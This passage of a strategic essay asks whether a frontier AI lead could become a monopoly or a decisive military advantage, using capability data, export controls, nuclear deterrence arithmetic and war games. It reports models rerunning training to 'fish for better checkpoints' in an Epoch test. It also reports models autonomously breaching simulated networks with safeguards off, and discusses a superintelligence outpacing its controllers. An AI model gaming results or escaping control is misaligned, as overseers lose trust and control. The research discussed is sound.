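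The measure also leaves out much of the progress made in the flat years, when OpenAI's models improved greatly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls therefore does not mean that the speed of AI progress changed by the same factor.

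The figures also describe only one company. OpenAI's lead grew if it alone sped up, but lead times stayed the same if everyone sped up together. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. But OpenAI measured loss on its private code, and Mowshowitz notes that differences in data and in how models divide up text make such scores hard to compare between companies. We can use the two curves to judge whether each company is speeding up, but not how far apart the companies are.

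### Comparing the companies

The Epoch Capabilities Index is cruder than loss but covers all the main developers. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In late 2026 a pseudonymous writer broke the index down by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another series of LessWrong comments, and found that OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up at different times, rather than the whole field accelerating at once. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and it took the lead. Anthropic's progress showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

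OpenAI did not pull further ahead in 2025, as it should have if its advantage had been self-reinforcing. OpenAI and Anthropic each had one period of faster progress, about a year apart, and Anthropic's later one erased OpenAI's lead. nostalgebraist suspects that both periods came from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

METR explains Anthropic's burst differently. In a separate assessment of the company, summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. This is better evidence for the premise than the loss curve,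 because it concerns the feedback loop itself. But even if METR is right, the company that gained most from the loop had been behind, so a developer does not need to be first for AI to speed up its research.

By October 2026 the leading companies were close together on the index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and another Claude model tied just below at 166. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. These gaps are hard to reconcile with a lead that has been compounding for years. They are weaker evidence about the last few months, because the index leaves out unreleased models. METR's chart includes an internal OpenAI model, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between it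 and GPT-6.2, the best released model.

### Can AI do the research yet?

A lead can reinforce itself only if the leader's AI is good at making better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind the growth in code and experiments.

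Epoch AI tested the harder part of the job, coming up with something new (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

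Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. A generous reading would raise Sol's score to 35%, but its method made training much slower, and Owen and Bye think Sol arrived at it by copying older techniques. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). A human researcher would have had to check everything the models reported, which would use up some of the time AI is supposed to save.

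Newer models already knew about the human technique, so they could not take the same test. They still failed to match the technique's results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. The models therefore have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

Epoch AI's test covered only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that models are improving exceptionally fast. The test is also weak evidence about human teams that use AI for the parts it does well, which is how the companies work now and how METR thinks Anthropic doubled its speed. But those teams still depend on people for new ideas, and people can change employers or have the same idea as someone at a rival company. The premise requires an AI that can come up with the ideas itself, which neither company's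 model could do in the test, and one company must have it before the others.

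## Can the leader keep rivals from catching up?

Suppose one company does build an AI that can invent better AI by itself. The monopoly premise holds only if the company or its government can make that advantage permanent before a rival builds or copies something as good. Nearly all the evidence is about how long rivals take to catch up, since nobody has yet tried to make a lead in AI permanent.

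### What protects a lead and what wears it away

| What protects the leader | Why it helps | How rivals get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Training and running the best models takes huge numbers of advanced chips | Smuggling, renting chips abroad, making their own, methods that need fewer chips |
| Capital | Followers may not be able to afford the largest training runs | Falling prices, government money |
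| Secrecy | Rivals have to rediscover the leader's methods | Published research, staff who change employers, theft, open-weight models |
| User data | Users' questions and corrections show the leader what to improve | Distillation, or a popular product of their own |
| Models that help build their successors | The best model speeds up work on the next one | A slightly worse model also speeds up its owner's work |
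| Sabotage | The leader could use its AI to damage rivals' systems | Good defences, the threat of retaliation |

Chips are probably the leader's strongest protection at the moment. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that computing power gives the United States a larger advantage than its models do. By his figures, American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%.

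Capital protects the leader less than the size of the investments suggests. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, as Stewart (2026) reported in the 8 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*. An ability that only a rich company can afford one year is soon cheap for everybody. (As Amodei argued after the release of R1, companies spend such savings on smarter models, so falling prices help followers reach the leader's old position and not necessarily its new one.)

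A leader also has to block many routes at once. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long an outsider needs to get an adequate substitute for a model that its developer withholds. Each route, such as theft, distillation, independent development or a release by some other company, has a rate λ, and by itself would take 1/λ years on average. The outsider needs only one of them to work, so the rates add up:

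expected time = 1 ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …)

An outsider might have three routes to a substitute that would take, on their own, an average of two, three and six years. Their rates are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 per year, which add up to 1, so the outsider can expect a substitute after one year. If the leader completely blocks the two-year route, the expected wait rises to two years. If it blocks only the six-year route, the wait rises to 1.2 years. Commey assumes that the routes are independent, which favors the outsider, because a chip shortage would slow several of them together. But the arithmetic shows why blocking one well-known route tends to delay rivals less than the leader hopes.

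### The American monopoly on the bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. The American government tried to keep its monopoly, starting during the war, when General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set out to buy up the world's uranium. In 1946 Congress banned the sharing of nuclear secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, about two months before the first Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for it.

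The Soviet Union used several routes to the bomb at once. Its troops found about a hundred tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet weapon was close to a copy. The US government published a general account of the project within days of Hiroshima. The bombing of Hiroshima also showed that an atomic bomb was possible, which had been the most valuable secret. Soviet physicists would have built a bomb without the spies, probably a year or two later.

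The atomic bomb case is strong evidence against the idea that a determined government can keep a decisive technology to itself. It is weaker evidence about how much a four-year monopoly helps. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and during those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. A defender of the winner-take-all claim can correctly answer that the Americans never seriously tried to turn their monopoly into domination, although Russell and von Neumann wanted them to, so nobody knows how such an attempt would have ended.

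A lead in AI could be easier to lose than a lead in nuclear weapons, but also easier to extend. Bomb-makers needed reactors and enrichment plants that took years to build, while a stolen model is a set of files that a thief with enough chips can use at once. But the leader might also use its AI to help build a better one, an advantage that owning a bomb doesn't give.

Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. In his annual letter for 2025, quoted by Roggeveen for the Lowy Institute, he doubts that the United States could hold a monopoly, "just as it could not keep it over the bomb", unless its advantage is decisive immediately.

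Roggeveen replies that it depends on which war we have in mind. The Second World War would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first. In the Cold War, it is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference. This seems right, and it means that the value of a lead depends on the leader's situation as well as on the lead's length. The United States dropped its first bomb on a city three weeks after the first test because it was already fighting a war. A lead of a few months could matter enormously to a country at war. The government of a country at peace would have to be willing to start a conflict to get as much out of the same lead.

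### A company's lead and a country's lead

One government programme held everything that mattered in 1945, but in AI it is spread across several competing American companies, whose ranking keeps changing. On 28 October 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models. By 18 November models from Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places. In data from the code editor Cursor, the most popular model changed nearly every month of 2025, according to *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society by Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of building American businesses in China.

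No company has a monopoly, but the United States may still have one. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the start of 2026 was American. That record supports the claim that America leads, but it doesn't show who controls the lead. To use it against another country, the American government would first have to obtain the models by contract, by law or by taking over a company, and some companies might resist.

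The country's lead is also harder to protect when several companies share it. If three companies have nearly the same abilities, a thief needs to break into only the least secure one. Similarly, if one company withholds a dangerous model, the delay lasts only until a competitor releases something comparable.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025. An American measure that cripples one Chinese developer leaves the others in place, and Washington can't know which of them will matter next year. But the Chinese developers share one supply of chips, which is a weakness. Ten percent of the world's computing power is a lot for one project, but much less if dozens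 of companies divide it.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap count the months between the releases of an American model and a Chinese or open-weight model that matches it. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap a good deal. The table combines figures from Epoch AI with tests by two government bodies, CAISI in the United States and AISI in Britain.

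| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average (between 4 and 14) |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and closed models on short cybersecurity tasks | About 4 months |
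| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests and some from the definition of the lag. Scores rise in jumps as new models are released, so a new Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to measure the lag. If American models score 110 on 1 April and 120 on 1 July, and a Chinese model scores 115 on 1 August, the Chinese model is four months behind the last American model it beats, one month behind the next one above it, and two and a half months behind a line drawn through the American scores. scaling01 prefers lines fitted to the data, which at least don't depend on when a particular model happened to be released.

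A percentage gap in test scores is not a lead time, nor is it a good measure of the capability gap. When both sides approach full marks on the same tests, the percentage shrinks even if the follower is as many months behind as before. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3%, the lowest on record, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. This decline doesn't show that China will draw level by the new year.

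Measured in months, the gap did narrow somewhat in 2026. AISI estimates that open models trailed by six to ten months on cybersecurity for most of 2025 and by four to seven in mid-2026, The Decoder reports in *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Graylin's estimate is much lower, at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from a range of 12 to 14. He gives no method, and CAISI's result from the same spring is about three times as large. A lag of four to eight months fits most of the measurements. That is short by Cold War standards, but even a four-month lag is a real difference in ability. Epoch AI's figure reflects an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

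### Distillation and chips

On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and say it makes their development much faster and cheaper. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1 came out, so that claim can only apply to later versions.

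If the agencies are right about the core, China's position depends on continued access to American models, and the United States could lengthen its lead by cutting off that access. Reuters examined the question in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

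Both sides had interests at stake. A review of documents can show that distillation is common, but not how many months it saves. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model further. They could then reuse the answers without going back to OpenAI. They also warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

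Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can't reproduce all of the stronger model's abilities, and the follower still needs chips. It is a poor way to overtake the leader because it requires a stronger model to learn from. But it can keep a follower only a few months behind indefinitely, which is enough to prevent a monopoly.

American companies have since made distillation harder. According to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of these safeguards. This modestly supports the American official's view. In the same week, though, Z.AI released a much smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times the size.

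The American government has closed a large gap in its chip controls. Chinese companies could not freely import Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American buyers. Trade data suggest that smugglers had moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia alone, according to Stewart.

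Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to sources cited by The Business Times. With yearly releases, the average age of its flagship model would rise from three months to six. If each new model came as close to the frontier as before, Moonshot's lag would therefore grow by three months on average, and by six months just before a release. The lag would grow by more if the new models were also weaker. Other Chinese companies might release models of their own between Moonshot's.

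Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. This is only slightly more than the gap CAISI measured for DeepSeek in April, and well within the range Epoch AI recorded for earlier years. Even on a pessimistic forecast for China, the measures would restore roughly the lead the United States used to have.

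Controls may also push Chinese developers to rely less on the United States. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks how often programmers made their own working copies of language-model projects on the code-sharing site GitHub around the dates of major American restrictions. Copying rose by 0.143 per project per week for projects associated with China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The timing fits a reaction to the controls, but the increase in copying was small, and much else was happening in Chinese AI in those years.

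Graylin argues that denying China chips speeds up its development of its own, but he concedes that Chinese chips are still one to two generations behind. Export controls can therefore work for several years and backfire later. A supporter of the winner-take-all claim who expects superintelligence by 2028 has little reason to worry about the later effect.

### If the follower stays close

Graylin doubts there is anything left to monopolise, because he argues that AI models are becoming a commodity. No laboratory stays on top for long, and the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Some of Alibaba's small Qwen models run on an iPhone and perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. When something is cheap and plentiful, he writes, the advantage passes from whoever makes the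 best version to whoever uses it most effectively across the economy. He thinks China is doing well at this, with more than 700 million downloads of Qwen models worldwide.

This is persuasive for most of what people do with AI. A business that wants to translate its manuals will take the model at a tenth of the price. But a few percent can matter a great deal for jobs that only the best model can do, such as finding a flaw in a well-defended network or making a discovery in AI research. The winner-take-all claim is about those jobs. Falling prices for last year's abilities don't show that this year's are a commodity, and download figures aren't evidence about the most advanced models.

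Kahl's forecast is consistent with both observations. He expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American companies keep a lead in the most advanced models and services while Chinese companies spread cheaper, slightly less advanced AI around the world and build it into machines and factories. A country can also be ahead in one AI race and behind in another. An earlier article by Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, identifies at least five separate races, including those to innovate, to use AI in national security and to use it in the economy.

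Kahl thought this outcome more likely after Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. But China's government required Chinese companies to get approval before buying, and by Graylin's account none had bought any by the spring. The November rule then tightened controls again. The forecast doesn't depend on the H200, however, because China would still be strong in manufacturing without it.

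Kahl's two-sided world can last only if a lead in one area doesn't carry over to the others. Wang describes a party in San Francisco at which someone told him not to worry about manufacturing, "Because AI will solve it for us." If that person is right, the country with the best AI gets the factories too, and the two-sided world is temporary. If factories, power stations and trained workers still take years to build up, however capable the AI is, then China has time to copy the AI while the United States builds the factories. Wang takes the second view, and adds that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

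### Models that outsiders can't see

Defenders of the monopoly premise can fairly reply that the figures above compare only models the public can use. The leading companies hold back their most advanced models, so the true gap is probably larger than the published one. Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means* attributes this caveat to Epoch AI itself. Outsiders also can't distill an unreleased model, because they can't ask it questions. Chinese companies can hold models back too, but they have less computing power to build them.

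Public tests may also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the lag of open models by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. On that basis, a four-month lag would really be seven or eight months. The private tests may overstate the gap, since testers often run Chinese models through outside providers that can make them perform worse. But a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), also found Moonshot's newest model significantly below the latest frontier models.

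Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict Claude Mythos Preview was an early trial of holding a model back. By June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had overtaken the attempt. AISI's evidence suggests this was premature, because GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were older than Mythos. Graylin mentions two more damaging points: reports that unauthorised people had gained access to Mythos, and new benchmarks on which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did as well on cybersecurity. If he is right, Anthropic lost customers through a restriction that gave the United States little that the public didn't already have.

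A government could keep rivals further behind by making every leading American company withhold its best models and by guarding those models much more closely. The companies would then lose the revenue that pays for their chips and the user data that improves their products. If this and the new controls stretched the real gap to a year, the leader would have a year to make its advantage permanent, compared with the four years the United States had as the only country with the atomic bomb.

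## Does better AI give its owner power over other states?

A leader that was a year ahead would still have to turn its better AI into power over governments that don't want to obey it. It could try to become so much richer than they are that they have little choice but to obey, or strong enough to defeat them in a war.

### Inventing a technology and using it

Many political scientists have thought that a country becomes the most powerful by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's summary of this view, that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". On a 2025 podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding listed the usual examples: British cotton textiles in the first Industrial Revolution, German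 chemicals in the second, and cars and consumer electronics in the later competition between the United States and Japan.

Ding (2024) disputes this view in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership*, arguing that states gain power through general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which many industries can use but which raise productivity only after spreading for a long time. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States pulled ahead economically because machine tools and interchangeable parts spread through so much of its industry. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but American companies used computers in more of the economy. In Ding's account, the countries that pulled ahead were good at training large numbers of ordinary engineers. A review of his book for the IMF (2024) applies his criticism to the race between China and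 the United States to master AI.

The most successful country in each of the three industrial revolutions did not get anything like a decisive strategic advantage. This fits Hanson's point about the first countries to industrialise, though three cases are a small sample and historians can argue about each of them.

In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Klaassen and McDonald (2026) use Ding's argument against what they call a "winner-takes-all race for AI supremacy". They write that a model close to the frontier is good enough for most purposes, and that the benefits go to the country that uses AI throughout its factories, transport and public services. They think China may be years ahead in doing this. China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and 18 fully automated port terminals, and 72% of people there say they trust AI, compared with 32% in the United States.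 They make an exception for some military uses, where a few milliseconds might be decisive.

Some of Klaassen and McDonald's evidence is weak. Many industrial robots repeat a fixed movement and use little or no AI. They also describe Tsinghua University's Agent Hospital as a facility where virtual doctors treat thousands of patients a day, but the 2024 original was a simulation in which the patients were AI characters too. Ding himself disagrees with them about who is ahead, and told The Wire China that he thinks the United States is better than China at spreading key technologies. The theory doesn't settle which country will benefit most from AI, but it does count against the winner-take-all claim, because a country that has built the best AI has only begun the work that would make it powerful, and other countries can do that work at the same time.

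### Would AI need decades to spread?

The best reply to Ding is that AI could do the work that made earlier technologies slow to spread. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and left everything else as it was. The big gains came decades later, after engineers had redesigned factories around many small motors. If an AI could do most work, a company could run thousands of copies as soon as the system was available. They could redesign the company's factories and write its software without the years it takes to train human engineers.

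Many AI researchers expect something like this. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Rendall and colleagues also mention the sceptics' answer that even the most brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. AI researchers don't necessarily know how long it takes to build, say, a power station, so the survey is better evidence of how quickly AI could produce ideas than of how quickly those ideas could be put to use.

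Suppose an industry needs ten years to adopt a new technology, seven for skilled work and three for construction and official approval. If AI did all the skilled work instantly, adoption would take three years. A follower four to eight months behind would still have time to copy the AI, as Wang expects, and might finish first if it was better at construction. To pull far ahead economically, the leader would need AI that also sped up the physical work, for example by running factories that build more robots.

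### The Manhattan Trap

AI might give a state a military advantage before it transforms the whole economy. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman examine the case for an American race to superintelligence. They grant its main assumptions, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival, and work out what else would follow.

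A decisive military advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, as their argument about gradual progress implies. It also requires a way to defeat an opponent's second strike. The United States would probably win an all-out war against China, they suggest, but it won't risk losing a major city to do so. Katzke and Futerman don't argue that superintelligence could remove that risk. They argue that anyone who recommends racing has to assume it could, and that the assumption has awkward consequences:

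1. If an American project is about to defeat the Chinese and Russian deterrents, those countries have a reason to attack it first, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argue. They might even use small nuclear weapons and hope that the war stays limited.
2. Tighter security doesn't solve this. If rivals can steal the project's results, they keep up and nobody gets a decisive advantage. If they can't steal them, they have more reason to attack.
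3. If the project survives, its owner has a system that can overpower any army and that improved too quickly for anyone to develop reliable ways of controlling it.
4. If the owner does control it, the few people in charge have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign governments. A race to protect democracy could therefore end it at home.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that a race would defeat its own purpose and that the United States and China would both do better to hold back. They call this a trust dilemma, in which a country should race only if it expects the other to. In their numerical example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If p is the probability that the other country holds back, holding back scores 10p on average and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever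 p is above 1/9. They therefore think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

The conclusion depends heavily on the score of 2 for racing alone. An advocate of racing thinks building superintelligence alone and controlling it would be the best outcome. If we replace the 2 with 12, racing is better whatever the other country does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman base the low score on the dangers they list, so anyone who thinks those dangers are small will not accept the score.

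The danger of a preventive attack is probably the most open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless computing project. They add that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly, and that the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Public statements by AI executives may also make an attack more likely. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's hope that military superiority could lead to an "eternal 1991", which is unlikely to reassure China or Russia.

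### Three hundred warheads

To see how hard it would be to defeat nuclear retaliation, suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attack destroys each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. On average, three would survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the attacker would have about a 95% chance of facing retaliation. To reduce that chance to 5%, it would need to destroy each warhead with a probability of about 0.9998.

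The result changes a great deal if the warheads' fates are linked. All the cases in this table are invented.

| Case | Average number of warheads that can hit back | Chance that none can |
|---|---|---|
| 300 warheads, each destroyed independently with probability 0.99 | 3 | 5% |
| 600 warheads, otherwise the same | 6 | 0.2% |
| 300 warheads, and missile defences stop nine in ten of the survivors | 0.3 | 74% |
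| 300 warheads on ten submarines, each submarine destroyed with probability 0.99 | 3 | 90% |
| 300 independent warheads, and a 50% chance that the attacker disables the whole command network | 1.5 | 52% |

The submarine case has the same average as the first case, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 5% to 90% because the attacker has to succeed only ten times. In the last case, a single failure makes every surviving warhead useless because nobody can order a launch. Doubling the number of warheads still leaves the chance of no retaliation above 50%, because they all depend on the same network. A state that fears superintelligence should therefore worry less about the size of its arsenal than about anything the whole arsenal shares, such as a communications system or a method of hiding.

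States have long known about this problem. British submarines carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as "dead hand", so that someone could still launch missiles after an attack on Moscow. Such arrangements make a surprise attack less attractive but an accidental war more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn that a weaker state that is losing ground might hand even more of the launch decision to machines.

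The political scientist James Fearon argues that a threatened state could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think AI might track submarines and mobile missile launchers or make missile defences nearly perfect. Neither side can be very confident, since no one knows what a superintelligence could invent.

The attacker also can't rehearse the attack. Even if its own AI predicted a 90% chance of no retaliation, the government would have to risk several of its cities on an estimate that nobody had tested. This favours deterrence, but only if leaders are cautious and well informed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the mere impression that a rival could find and destroy a country's missiles would put that country close to hair-trigger alert.

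### Evidence from hacking tests

A cyberattack is one way to cause a shared failure of a command network, and AI has become much better at hacking in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the British institute has built. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break the institute's small network. Zero Energy has stronger security than that network, and Zero Energy's designers did not plant a way in. Both Astra models broke it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

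According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. But no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. The lack of a security team matters most for a comparison with war, because a military that noticed an intruder could disconnect machines, change its codes or raise its alert level. An attack on a nuclear command network fails if the other side discovers it a few hours too early. Unlike company networks, nuclear command systems also use specialised equipment and keep much of it off the internet.

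Results on real products are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the most difficult ones.

These results are weak evidence on whether AI could disable a nuclear arsenal. They are better evidence that a modest lead can matter, because models went from never breaking a network to always breaking it in one generation. A country whose defenders had only the older model would have been vulnerable. That might not last, though, since a country a few months behind would soon have a model that could look for the same flaws and repair them.

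### How large a gap would be enough?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether being one step ahead could ever be decisive. They imagine AI capability as a series of levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level, AI can defeat anyone one level below. Winning may instead require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Military strength might still depend mainly on having many weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics could limit how fast a leader builds them.

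A rival would also try to stop the gap from growing that large, by theft or sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security at two or three on a common five-level scale, where level five can keep out the most capable states. They acknowledge that none of this is conclusive, because AI might also help companies defend themselves.

They use these doubts to revise the prisoner's dilemma. At first, a country scores 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the other races. They lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates think. They conclude that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

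This is correct only in a narrow sense. With the new scores, a country that races does equally well if its rival holds back (3 either way) and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0). On the scores alone, it still has a reason to race. The case against racing therefore depends on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other arguments, that racing makes the rival more likely to race and that cooperation has its own benefits. Both are plausible, but they are claims about how governments would react, and there is very little direct evidence about that.

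### War games

Some indirect evidence comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two for governments and two for technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team chooses up to two actions of any kind, from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan, and decides how to use its research capacity. It can keep its choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that builds it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

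The games often ended with "winners take all rather than winner takes all", because several teams reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman would expect. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Occasionally a team gained enough cyber power to win before anyone had built the most advanced AI.

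Teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team broke the agreement. No team delayed its final system because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators gave almost every team the choice. Yet nearly all the games that ended well involved cooperation.

The games are useful for finding moves that a planner might overlook, such as an attack by the runner-up, but not for estimating how often real governments would make them. The three main facilitators had helped design the game and also judged its results. Their recollections are the main data, and they filled in reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Many of the players worked in AI or were training for careers in AI governance, and most were Europeans or Americans, including those who played the Chinese government. The designers deliberately made AI progress faster in the game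 than they expected in reality, though actual progress later turned out closer to the game than to their expectations. The rules probably also encouraged some of the results. A facilitator could introduce a breakthrough that let several teams finish together, and a player who started a war in the last turn didn't have to play through the consequences.

### Could both sides misjudge who is ahead?

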